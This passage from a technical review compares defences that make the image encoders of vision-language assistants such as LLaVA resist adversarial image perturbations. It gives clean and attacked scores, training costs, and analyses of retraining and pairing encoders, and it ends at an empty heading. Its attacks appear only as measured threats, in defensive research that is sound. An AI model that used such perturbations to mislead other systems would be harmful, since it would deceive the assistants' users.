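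Nie and colleagues tested R-Adapt⁺ in assistants on 300 COCO pictures, with a caption request and three questions for each. The attack, at the large radius of 16/255, tries to make the assistant mistake one object in the picture for another. An answer counts as correct if it identifies the original object. The anchor's training radius varies between rows.

| Assistant | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
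|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no defence | 100.0 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA, R-Adapt⁺ at 4/255 | 100.0 | 38.7 | 100.0 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA, R-Adapt⁺ at 16/255 | 99.3 | 85.3 | 98.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, no defence | 100.0 | 28.7 | 100.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, R-Adapt⁺ at 4/255 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, R-Adapt⁺ at 16/255 | 100.0 | 75.3 | 98.3 | 72.4 |

The Qwen3-VL result is useful because the model's vision encoder has a different design from CLIP's, and few robust-encoder methods have been tried on anything so recent. The undefended assistants score 100% on clean images, though, so the test is too easy to show a moderate loss of quality. An assistant would get full marks even if it left out an object's colour or miscounted the horses, as LLaVA sometimes does with FARE⁴. R-Adapt might well lead to fewer such errors, but nobody has published CIDEr or ordinary VQA scores for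 it.

The attack also seems fairly weak. The undefended LLaVA still identifies the object in a fifth of the attacked pictures, whereas a white-box attack at a quarter of the radius leaves it with no correct answers on VQAv2.

Nie and colleagues did not test text reading, the ability that a blurring filter is most likely to harm. In LLaVA the filter could also cancel the advantage of a larger input. A picture 336 pixels wide can hold patterns that repeat up to 168 times across it, compared with 112 for a picture 224 pixels wide. At its usual strength, the filter keeps only 2% of the contrast of a pattern that repeats 112 times, and less of anything finer. The larger picture would lose almost all its extra detail, which raised the TextVQA score of LLaVA with standard CLIP by roughly 8 points. Testing this version of LLaVA on TextVQA would take little compute, because only the anchor needs training.

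### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

FARE and most of its successors keep the new encoder's vectors close to the original's. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become, however good the fine-tuning. Their main evidence comes from their stronger, combined attack at 8/255. Under it, LLaVA's average caption score is 13.0 with FARE⁴ and 11.2 with Sim-CLIP⁴, but about three times as high with encoders trained adversarially on web-scale data from the start, with no requirement to stay near CLIP.

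They also tested AdPO, a 2025 method that uses preference optimisation, a technique language model developers use to make a model favour one answer over another. AdPO adjusts the vision encoder so that the assistant favours the correct output on a clean picture over the misleading output that an attack would produce. For a photograph of a yellow train, that means raising the probability of "a yellow train" relative to "a yellow bus".

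Malik and colleagues found that AdPO improves on FARE⁴ on COCO captions and VQAv2, both on clean images and under attack, but they describe the two as similarly limited under the combined attack at 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, FARE⁴ scores 17.9 on COCO and 19.1 on VQAv2, so AdPO remains far behind the robustly pretrained encoders despite its advantage. They conclude that a better training objective doesn't raise the limit on robustness.

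The results do show that FARE⁴, Sim-CLIP⁴ and AdPO all do badly under this attack. They don't show that closeness to CLIP is the reason, because the encoders that do better also had far more adversarial training on far more varied pictures. Other evidence suggests that the data and the amount of training matter more:

- Malik and colleagues built an assistant around a classifier that had adversarial training on ImageNet alone and never had to match CLIP. It scored 7.3 on captions under the combined attack, worse than FARE⁴. It is a smaller network, which may explain part of the difference, but freedom from CLIP clearly wasn't enough.
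- TeCoA doesn't have to stay near CLIP's image vectors either. Inside LLaVA at 4/255, TeCoA⁴ scores 35.3 on attacked COCO pictures and FARE⁴ scores 40.9.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the closeness term in dual adversarial fine-tuning. If closeness limited robustness, lowering the weight should have helped. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the average caption score at 2/255 from 41.5 to 38.3. Raising it to 5 also reduced the score, to 39.4, so there is a best value, but the penalty for too little closeness was at least as large as the penalty for too much.

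TeCoA⁴ does resist targeted attacks better than FARE⁴ at 16/255, far beyond the training radius, which gives the objection some support.

In principle, an encoder can match CLIP on ordinary photographs and still be robust. The two goals conflict only when two pictures are so similar that a third lies within the radius of both, as with the two signs that differ only in faint lettering. At a radius of 4/255, this requires that the two pictures differ by at most 8 steps in every pixel value, which almost never happens with unrelated photographs. For other pictures, the limit is what a network of this size can learn from two passes over ImageNet.

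An encoder must stay close to CLIP's vectors to work as a drop-in replacement. If it moves far from them, every assistant that uses it needs a newly trained projector and language model. The same FARE⁴ encoder works in both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining either. AdvFLYP's gain of 3.2 points came from zero-shot classification, which uses no projector, so part of the benefit of closeness must come from keeping what CLIP had learned.

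A developer who plans to retrain the assistant anyway needs only this second benefit. To find out whether keeping the encoder close to the original reduces the retrained assistant's robustness, someone would have to train two encoders on the same web pictures for the same number of steps, one with FARE's frozen target and one without, and then train a LLaVA around each.

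## Can large-scale robust pretraining close the gap?

Robust pretraining nearly closes the gap with LLaVA-1.5's usual encoder. LLaVA with ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained on more than a billion web images, loses about one point each on VQAv2, TextVQA and POPE, while LLaVA with FARE⁴ loses 8 to 19. Some of that improvement comes from ΔCLIP's size and training data, which would also help an ordinary encoder, so the loss from robustness itself is larger than these differences.

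### Adversarial training from the first step

TeCoA and FARE fine-tune a pretrained CLIP encoder for two epochs on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues instead trained ΔCLIP adversarially from scratch on DataComp-1B, a public collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The encoder is a ViT-H/14, which has about twice as many weights as the ViT-L/14 in LLaVA.

The task is the one CLIP itself trained on. For a batch of $n$ pictures with captions, let $c_{ik}$ be the cosine between the vector of picture $i$ and the vector of caption $k$, and let $\tau$ be the temperature. The loss is

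$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when a picture matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when a caption matches its own picture better than the other pictures. At each training step, an attack searches for perturbations of the pictures that maximize $L$, and the optimizer then adjusts the image encoder to reduce it.

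The main difference from TeCoA's loss is that captions replace class names. Captions mention colours, numbers and actions, and sometimes repeat the words on a sign. An encoder has to keep these details to match pictures to captions, whereas it can lose them under TeCoA's loss.

The text encoder was pretrained on unperturbed data and stays frozen during the adversarial training, so the captions are fixed targets. Wang and colleagues used another model to write half of the captions, making them richer than the web originals. They also gave the encoder a second task, taken from a method called CoCa, in which a text decoder must produce the caption from the picture. They found in early experiments that this task improved both clean and robust performance.

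### What it costs to train

Adversarial training on billions of full-size pictures would take a huge amount of compute, so Wang and colleagues used small pictures and weak attacks for most of the run. The last column of this table is a rough estimate, found by multiplying the number of pictures by the patches in each and by the passes through the encoder (one per attack step, plus one for the weight update).

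| Stage | Picture size | Patches | Attack steps | Radius | Pictures | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

The run processed about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats, or between four and five passes over the dataset. Training on all of them at the settings of the last stage would have taken nearly nine times as much computation. By the same count, the run took about 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same schedule would have.

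The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, which has 256 of Google's AI chips (the 512 counts two cores per chip), or roughly 1,800 chip-days. LLaVA-1.5's own training takes about nine A100-days. FARE's fine-tuning uses about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP, while ΔCLIP's image encoder used slightly more than the original CLIP's. Robust pretraining therefore takes about 500 times as much computation as FARE. A developer who downloads the finished encoder avoids this training, but a ViT-H/14 takes about twice the computation per picture when the assistant is in use.

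The shortcuts come from an earlier project, AdvXL. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a small ViT-B/16 with ImageNet. With full-size images throughout, the model reached 75.5% clean accuracy and 54.5% under attack. Shrinking the images to 112 × 112 during the long first stage saved three quarters of the computation and lowered the two scores to 73.0% and 52.5%. Using one attack step in that stage instead of three left accuracy under attack unchanged. Without the short final stage, which used full-size images and stronger attacks, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%.

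Their scaling experiments also bear on whether narrow training data causes the loss of clean accuracy. They trained one ViT-L/16 on ImageNet and another on ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many pictures, using the same total number of training samples. Clean accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1%, so more varied pictures helped even without longer training. With 2.56 billion samples from the web collection LAION-400M, clean accuracy was 80.5% and accuracy under attack was 62.2%. A ViT-H/14 trained with 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B reached 83.3% and 68.2%. Both accuracies rose together and showed no sign of levelling off. But all these encoders finished their training on ImageNet and were tested on it, so the scores don't show how well they handle anything else.

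### Clean scores in LLaVA

ΔCLIP can't directly replace LLaVA's usual encoder because its vectors contain 1,280 numbers instead of 1,024 and don't fit the existing projector. Wang and colleagues trained a new LLaVA around ΔCLIP with the usual recipe, without adversarial attacks. (The next section covers their adversarial training of the assistant.) The table compares the LLaVA trained without attacks with one that uses the standard CLIP encoder at the same input size, 336 × 336.

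| Test | Standard CLIP | ΔCLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 76.6 | 75.9 | −0.7 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 61.8 | −0.2 |
| TextVQA | 46.1 | 45.1 | −1.0 |
| POPE (mean F1) | 85.9 | 84.8 | −1.1 |
| ScienceQA | 69.6 | 68.0 | −1.6 |
| VizWiz | 54.1 | 52.2 | −1.9 |
| MME | 1511.3 | 1441.5 | −69.8 |

ΔCLIP is slightly worse on all seven tests. The largest loss is on MME, where random answers score about 750 points. Counting only points above that, the assistant scores 9% lower with ΔCLIP. Different training data may explain part of this loss, because MME includes questions about identifying landmarks, and how well an encoder recognizes landmarks depends on which web pictures it was trained on.

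TextVQA shows the clearest recovery. ΔCLIP loses 1 point, while FARE⁴ lost 19 in the same comparison, even though ΔCLIP's last training stage used twice FARE⁴'s radius. So most of the lettering in TextVQA's photographs must be clear enough for a robust encoder to read.

Wang and colleagues also report caption scores, but compare ΔCLIP only with the standard encoder at 224 × 224. ΔCLIP scores 120.1 on COCO and 80.0 on Flickr30k, while the standard encoder scores 121.7 and 78.8. In the same table, ΔCLIP beats the standard encoder by 3.3 points on VQAv2 and 5.7 on TextVQA, but the 336-pixel comparison shows that this lead comes from ΔCLIP's larger input images.

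Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA scores 100.1 on COCO, 59.6 on VQAv2 and 29.8 on TextVQA with ΔCLIP, two to three times its scores with FARE⁴. It reads attacked images better with ΔCLIP than it reads clean images with FARE⁴.

### Scale isn't enough

Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with several robust encoders, which allows a comparison between kinds of pretraining. Two of them, AdvXL-H (a ViT-H/14) and AdvXL-G (a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights), were adversarially pretrained on web images and then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Two others, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, had only the web pretraining. The last, a ViT-B/16, was adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. All scores are on clean images, after ordinary training of the assistant.

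| Encoder | Adversarial training | COCO | Flickr30k | OKVQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP-L | none | 121.3 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web | 120.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 39.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web | 122.7 | 77.4 | 54.9 | 42.3 |
| AdvXL-H | web, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 59.5 | 51.2 | 21.0 |
| AdvXL-G | web, then ImageNet | 108.4 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 77.3 | 31.3 | 45.0 | 9.8 |

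AdvXL-G is the largest encoder in the table and classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly. But LLaVA with AdvXL-G scores only 22.6 on TextVQA, well below the 31.0 that Malik and colleagues measured with FARE⁴. Tuning the whole language model instead of a small set of added weights raises the score only to 24.3. LLaVA can hardly read text with the ViT-B/16, as with the ordinary ImageNet classifier that scored 11.2.

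The ImageNet stage looks like the cause. It uses 44.8 million samples, against 5.12 billion in pretraining, but that is still 35 passes over ImageNet, while FARE makes two. An encoder could easily lose its ability to read text in that many passes.

Another possibility is that AdvXL never learned to read text well. The project's code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, shows that both released encoders were trained on web images of 84 × 84 pixels, and that only the ImageNet images were larger. At that size, letters 40 pixels tall in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide shrink to about 3 pixels, so captions that quote a sign would have taught the encoder very little.

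This second explanation raises a doubt about what the AdvXLCLIP encoders are. Malik and colleagues describe them as AdvXL without its last stage, ImageNet fine-tuning. If so, AdvXLCLIP-H was trained only on 84-pixel pictures, and its score of 42.3 on TextVQA would be very surprising. Malik and colleagues state that all their robust encoders are public, but the repository lists only the two models with ImageNet fine-tuning. Hugging Face does host *delta clip l14 224*, a public ΔCLIP encoder that, judging by its name, is a ViT-L/14 for 224-pixel pictures. The AdvXLCLIP encoders may therefore be ΔCLIP models under another name. In that case, the table would still show that web pretraining can preserve the ability to read text and that AdvXL's recipe doesn't, but not how much of the damage the ImageNet stage did, because the encoders would also differ in picture size and captions.

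The assistants that read poorly still recognize objects fairly well. On POPE, AdvXL-G scores 82.4, above FARE⁴'s 77.1 and not far below standard CLIP's 86.4. AdvXLCLIP-L scores 83.4. Malik and colleagues also report accuracies for AdvXL-G, so the calculation that showed FARE⁴ overlooking objects can be repeated. Per 100 questions, assuming that half the objects are present, AdvXL-G overlooks 10.5 present objects and reports 6.3 absent ones. Standard CLIP overlooks 9.6 and reports 3.2, while FARE⁴ overlooks 16.8 and reports 3.0. AdvXL-G therefore finds nearly as many objects as standard CLIP but reports about twice as many absent ones. AdvXL-H shows almost the same pattern. It is unclear why these two encoders make the assistant more likely to say "yes".

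### Predicting which encoders will work

Training a LLaVA around every candidate encoder is slow, so Malik and colleagues looked for a cheap test that would predict the result. It first appeared in *Robust-LLaVA*, where Malik and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Take a robust encoder $\phi_r$ and the standard CLIP encoder $\phi_c$, and freeze both.
2. On ImageNet pictures, train a single matrix $W$ that translates the robust encoder's vectors into CLIP's, by minimizing the average of $\|\phi_c(x) - W\phi_r(x)\|_2^2$.
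3. Use $W\phi_r(x)$ for zero-shot classification with CLIP's text encoder, on several datasets, under an attack at 1/255.

The test works because $W$ can only transform information already in the encoder's output. If the robust encoder gives a train and a bus the same vector, say (3, 4), then every $W$ maps both to the same output, and no text can match one better than the other. If it gives them (3, 4) and (4, 3), some $W$ can enlarge the small difference enough to make it useful.

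In *Robust-LLaVA*, encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet, such as the ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101, fell below 60% on every dataset after this translation. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G kept most of their robustness and could also classify images the way CLIP does. The ranking was the same inside LLaVA, where the average caption scores under the strong combined attack at 8/255 were 32.9 for AdvXL-H, 34.4 for AdvXL-G and 7.3 for the ViT-B/16.

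This seems a reasonable test of robustness, though only three of the encoders in it were also tried in LLaVA, and the one that failed was by far the smallest. It is a weak guide to clean performance, since AdvXL-G does very well on it but reads text worse than FARE⁴. The test consists of classification, mostly of objects, and most classes can be recognised without reading. It also measures the quality of the single vector per picture that CLIP compares with texts, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. The published results don't include the AdvXLCLIP encoders, so nobody has shown that the test can separate the robust encoders that read well from those that don't. Adding a dataset of words or signs to step 3 might be enough to separate them.

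Malik and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that learning from images together with text is the critical factor and that scale with images alone is insufficient. The second claim doesn't follow, because their only image-only encoder in LLaVA, the ViT-B/16, was trained on just over a million images and so had neither text nor scale. To separate the effects of text and scale, someone would have to train a ViT-L/14 adversarially on billions of images without captions, for example with FARE's frozen-target loss, and put it into the same assistant.

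### What would an ordinary encoder of the same size score?

Wang and colleagues write that their models gain robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance". That is nearly true for a developer switching from LLaVA-1.5's standard encoder. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust training on clean performance, because ΔCLIP also has twice as many weights, newer training data, synthetic captions and the extra captioning task, which probably help it.

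The zero-shot results show how much these advantages can do.

| Test set | Standard CLIP-L, 336 pixels | ΔCLIP-H, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 61.0 | 68.3 |
| Cars | 79.4 | 91.7 |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 33.3 | 40.3 |
| Flowers | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 61.4 | 37.8 |

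ΔCLIP beats standard CLIP by 12 points at identifying car models. The gain almost certainly comes from the training data, since adversarial training is unlikely to make an encoder better at telling cars apart, and an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M gets 89.6%. An ordinary encoder with ΔCLIP's size and data would have the same advantage without the drawbacks of adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues don't report such an encoder, but there is a near match. AdvXL's frozen text encoder comes from CLIPA, a family of ordinary CLIP models trained with the same trick of shrinking the images. *CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) reports a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 81.1% in its title, apparently for a ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, which is ΔCLIP's size and data. ΔCLIP gets 74.8%, so the accuracy lost to robustness on ImageNet would be 6.3 points. The comparison with OpenAI's smaller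 encoder shows a loss of only 1.8 points.

The CLIPA encoder isn't a perfect match. It probably saw more than twice as many training samples, which would exaggerate the loss from robust training, and it had no synthetic captions. Still, a loss of around 6 points is plausible. The ViT-B/32 that Xing and colleagues trained on web pairs lost 7 points on ImageNet, even though it was trained against a much smaller perturbation radius of 1/255.

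For assistants, the closest thing to a fair comparison is AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same number of weights as standard CLIP-L. Malik and colleagues chose it as their main encoder for this reason. Its losses are larger than those of AdvXLCLIP-H on every test in the table:

| Test | Loss with the larger robust encoder (H) | Loss at matched size (L) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | −1.4 (a gain) | 1.0 |
| Flickr30k | 2.0 | 7.5 |
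| OKVQA | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| TextVQA | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Comparing the large robust encoder with the small standard one on TextVQA leaves out most of the loss. If a standard encoder gained as much from the larger size as the robust one did (3.3 points), a standard ViT-H/14 would score about 49 in Wang and colleagues' version of the test, and ΔCLIP's loss would be about 4 points (9%) instead of 1. FARE⁴ lost between a quarter and two fifths, so even by this estimate robust pretraining removes most of the loss.

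However, this estimate is too pessimistic if AdvXLCLIP-L is the 224-pixel ΔCLIP encoder. The standard encoder takes 336-pixel images, and image size alone changes its TextVQA score by about 8 points, so resolution could then account for the entire 3.9-point difference.

A group could settle most of this question by training LLaVA-1.5 around an ordinary ViT-H/14 from DataComp-1B at 336 pixels and running the seven tests used for ΔCLIP. That would take about a day on eight A100s, a tiny fraction of the compute used for ΔCLIP.

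### Where the loss persists

In an assistant, AdvXLCLIP-L's most convincing remaining loss is on Flickr30k captions, where it loses 9%, compared with less than 1% on COCO. Resolution can't explain the Flickr30k loss, because standard CLIP scores almost the same on Flickr30k at 224 pixels (78.8, in Wang and colleagues' tests) as at 336 (79.4, in Malik and colleagues' tests). Flickr30k's human captions are more detailed than COCO's, which suggests that the robust encoder still drops some of that detail. AdvXLCLIP-L also loses 3.1 points on VQAv2 and 2.9 on POPE, about a third of FARE⁴'s losses on those tests.

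The ImageNet-A results are harder to interpret. ΔCLIP scores 31 points below OpenAI's encoder, but this exaggerates the loss because OpenAI's encoder is unusually good at those photographs. The ordinary LAION encoder scores about the same as ΔCLIP. However, ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14 that takes 336-pixel images, so it ought to score well above the LAION encoder, which is smaller and takes smaller images. Their similar scores suggest that robustness lowers accuracy on hard photographs too.

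The loss is clearest on satellite images. ΔCLIP gets 37.8% of EuroSAT right, twice FARE⁴'s score but far below the standard encoder's 61.4%. A shortage of satellite images on the web is probably not the reason, because the ordinary encoder trained on LAION-400M, which also comes from the web, gets 62.3%. Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP's accuracy falls to 5.0%, below FARE⁴ (11.1%) and both TeCoA encoders, although it is far ahead of them on nearly every other dataset. About 1,800 chip-days of training on more than a billion images barely improved ΔCLIP's robustness on this task, as one would expect if the task depends on faint texture that an attacker can imitate.

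## What do retraining the assistant or adding a second encoder change?

Retraining LLaVA's projector and language model around FARE⁴ seems to recover roughly two fifths of the performance lost on COCO captions and almost none of that lost on text reading. Most of the damage therefore comes from the encoder itself, and only a small part from a poor fit between the encoder and the rest of the assistant.

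The table shows the share of its clean score that LLaVA loses when FARE⁴ replaces standard CLIP. The drop-in column comes from Schlarmann and colleagues. The columns for light (LoRA) and full tuning of the language model come from the 2026 study by Malik and colleagues.

| Test | Drop-in swap | Retrained, light tuning | Retrained, full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 11.3% | 10.4% | 6.8% |
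| Flickr30k captions | 20.5% | 16.3% | 18.7% |
| VQAv2 | 8.3% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| TextVQA | 25.6% | 27.7% | 25.9% |

Full tuning raised the COCO score by about 9 points with FARE⁴ and 5 with standard CLIP, so it helped the robust encoder more. But LLaVA's training data includes many COCO pictures, and the language model may simply have learned what FARE⁴'s output usually means in pictures of that kind. On the other three tests, the losses are about as large as after a swap, allowing for differences in samples and image sizes.

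Malik and colleagues also leave unclear which of these assistants they retrained. The appendix table captions describe full tuning for every assistant, but the scores for Sim-CLIP⁴ are identical to the second decimal in the tables for light and full tuning, so at least one of those labels must be wrong.

A better check is a second assistant that combines FARE⁴ with the large robust encoder AdvXL-G. It must have been trained with these encoders, because each has its own projector. It scores 67.9 on VQAv2, against 75.7 with standard CLIP, and 33.3 on TextVQA, against 44.1. Even with this training and a second encoder, the assistant still loses about a quarter of its reading score.

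Retraining the assistant doesn't make FARE⁴ more robust either. Under the combined attack at 4/255, the fully tuned FARE⁴ assistant in Malik and colleagues' earlier *Robust-LLaVA* scores 35.1 on COCO and 28.9 on VQAv2. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 40.9 and 30.5 after swapping in the encoder without retraining the assistant.

TeCoA should gain more from retraining because its output fits LLaVA's projector worse, but neither study includes it. Retraining is mainly useful because it lets developers use encoders that don't fit the existing projector at all. With the same light tuning, AdvXLCLIP-L averages 96.1 on clean captions and FARE⁴ averages 87.6. Under the combined attack at 8/255, their averages fall to 41.6 and 13.0.

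### Training the whole assistant on attacked pictures

Ordinary retraining uses clean pictures. Adversarial instruction tuning applies adversarial training to the second stage of LLaVA's training, where the assistant learns from questions and answers about pictures. The attack that perturbs each training picture computes its gradients through the whole assistant, so the language model also learns to answer correctly from the encoder's disturbed output.

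Wang and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both retrained the assistant on adversarial images. Malik and colleagues used three attack steps at 4/255 and updated only the projector and the language model. Wang and colleagues also updated the encoder, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. They trained two assistants around ΔCLIP, their robustly pretrained encoder. Δ²LLaVA⁴ used three attack steps at 4/255, and Δ²LLaVA⁸ used five at 8/255. Training Δ²LLaVA⁸ took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs, or about 48 GPU-days. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 training takes about nine GPU-days on faster A100s.

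**With standard CLIP, the method fails.** In Malik and colleagues' test, the average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and average question-answering accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5. The assistant didn't become more robust either, as its caption score under a single attack at 4/255 fell from 9.6 to 3.3. Wang and colleagues report only that their attempt produced a "completely crashed model".

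This is probably because the attack can change a standard encoder's output almost arbitrarily, so the training pictures stop being informative. Suppose that 60% of the pictures paired with the question "What vehicle is this?" show trains and the rest show buses. If the attack erases the difference between them in the encoder's output, the language model is right most often if it always answers "train". It may then give the same answer for clean pictures, even though the encoder's output for those is enough to tell trains from buses.

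**With a robust encoder, the method adds some robustness but lowers clean performance.** Wang and colleagues' results show how much depends on the radius:

| Assistant with ΔCLIP | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
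| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Δ²LLaVA⁴ offers a fairly good trade-off on VQAv2. Compared with ordinary training, it loses 1 point on clean pictures and gains 5.3 under attacks at 4/255, so it scores higher on average if attackers have altered more than 16% of the pictures. On COCO captions, that share must exceed 45%.

Δ²LLaVA⁸ is much harder to justify. It loses 11.5 points on clean COCO captions and 14 on Flickr30k, and on COCO it does worse than ordinary training even under attack at 4/255. It also loses most of the gain from robust pretraining on clean question answering. In the comparison with LLaVA's usual encoder, it scores 69.4 on VQAv2, close to FARE⁴'s 67.8 and well below the 75.9 of ordinary training around ΔCLIP. It keeps a large advantage over FARE⁴ only on text reading (38.9 against 27.1).

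The larger training radius does help against targeted attacks at 16/255. With ordinary training around ΔCLIP, the assistant produced the attacker's sentence in 55% of cases, not far below FARE⁴'s 65%. Δ²LLaVA⁴ lowered this to 20% and Δ²LLaVA⁸ to 3.3%. Perturbations that large may be visible, but these attacks are the clearest case in which a robust encoder alone wasn't enough.

Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern with AdvXLCLIP-L. Average question-answering accuracy fell from 51.9 to 49.4 on clean pictures, stayed at 43.0 under a single attack at 4/255, and rose from 25.9 to 30.2 under the combined attack at 8/255. They describe the clean loss as minimal and report that the average caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1. But the two scores behind the 92.1, 112.8 on COCO and 64.8 on Flickr30k, average 88.8. If those two scores are right, the clean loss on captions is 7.3 points, not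 4.0. The caption score gained only 1.9 points under the combined attack.

The two groups disagree about whether the encoder should change during this training. When Malik and colleagues let it change, the average caption score under the combined attack was 35.1, compared with 41.6 without any adversarial tuning. Wang and colleagues updated the encoder and still gained robustness, perhaps because they used a very low learning rate for it. A few hours of training with three-step attacks could easily undo some of what the encoder had learned from billions of pretraining samples. Malik and colleagues also tried attacking the images in LLaVA's first training stage and found no benefit worth the extra computation.

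### Opposite results on hallucination

Adversarial instruction tuning improved Malik and colleagues' assistant on POPE but made Wang and colleagues' slightly worse. The last column gives each assistant's F1 score on the random set minus its score on the adversarial set, where the absent objects are ones that usually appear in such scenes.

| Assistant | Random set | Popular set | Adversarial set | Mean | Random minus adversarial |
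|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary training | 85.4 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 4.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 87.4 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 5.7 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary training | 86.1 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 2.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 85.9 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 4.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 85.1 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 5.1 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that robust training improves the assistant's grasp of the picture's content, but a rise of 1.4 points is weak evidence for this. The mean for FARE⁴ differs by 0.6 between their two papers (77.7 and 77.1), so changes of about that size, including Δ²LLaVA⁴'s fall of 0.6, may not be meaningful.

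The radius can't fully explain the disagreement, since Δ²LLaVA⁴ and Malik and colleagues' assistant were both trained at 4/255. Whether the encoder stays frozen is a more plausible explanation, but the encoders and the starting scores also differ, and neither group explains the disagreement. Running POPE on the assistants whose encoder Malik and colleagues updated would be an easy way to test whether freezing matters.

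The two results seem more alike in the last column than in the means. At 4/255, the difference between the random and adversarial sets grows by 1.3 points in both studies, and at 8/255 it grows by 2.2. After drop-in swaps, however, the robust encoders lost about equally on all three sets. The difference may grow because training on attacked pictures teaches the language model to rely more on the general scene, which is hard for an attacker to change, and less on small details. Such an assistant would be more likely to report an absent knife because there is a fork. Counting its "yes" answers about absent objects would show whether this happens.

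### Pairing a robust encoder with standard CLIP

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues tested whether an assistant could get clean performance from one encoder and robustness from another. They gave LLaVA two encoders, each with its own projector, and trained the assistant on the output of both. They borrowed the idea from work that combined encoders to improve an assistant's perception of fine detail. The scores below use full tuning and a single attack, which is weaker than the combined attack.

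| Encoders | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 75.7 | 34.8 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 24.3 | 16.0 | 68.0 | 52.1 |
| AdvXL-G and standard CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 46.2 | 9.0 | 76.3 | 32.6 |
| FARE⁴ | 117.9 | 61.1 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 66.7 | 42.5 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE⁴ | 116.8 | 64.8 | 33.3 | 15.5 | 67.9 | 42.8 |

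On clean pictures, an assistant that pairs AdvXL-G with standard CLIP does as well as one with standard CLIP alone, and slightly better at reading text. Under attack, it loses nearly all the robustness of AdvXL-G, and on VQAv2 it does slightly worse than standard CLIP alone. Malik and colleagues conclude that the weakest encoder limits the robustness of the whole assistant.

The POPE results suggest why. In both pairs, the assistant answers almost as if AdvXL-G weren't there. The 2026 study gives both F1 and accuracy for the pairs, so the earlier calculation of overlooked and invented objects works for them too. Per 100 questions, assuming half the objects are present, the pair of AdvXL-G and standard CLIP overlooks 9.8 objects and invents 3.0, close to standard CLIP alone (9.6 and 3.2) and unlike AdvXL-G alone (10.5 and 6.3). The pair of AdvXL-G and FARE⁴ overlooks 15.6 and invents 3.0,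 close to FARE⁴ alone (16.8 and 3.0).

Ordinary training should lead the language model to rely on standard CLIP, because its output is more useful than the other encoder's on clean pictures. The training data contains no pictures on which an attack on one encoder makes the two disagree.

Adversarial tuning of the pair might teach the language model to fall back on the robust encoder, but neither study tried it. For example, if the robust encoder's output clearly indicates a bus, the language model could learn to reject contrary evidence from standard CLIP and use standard CLIP only to read the number on the bus. An attacker could then no longer make the assistant mistake the bus for a giraffe, but its reading of the number would be no safer than with standard CLIP alone.

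Pairing a robust encoder with standard CLIP probably also brings back the transfer problem. Images made to attack standard CLIP hardly affect an assistant that uses only a robust encoder, but an assistant with both would still contain the encoder those images target.

### Random noise instead of a robust encoder

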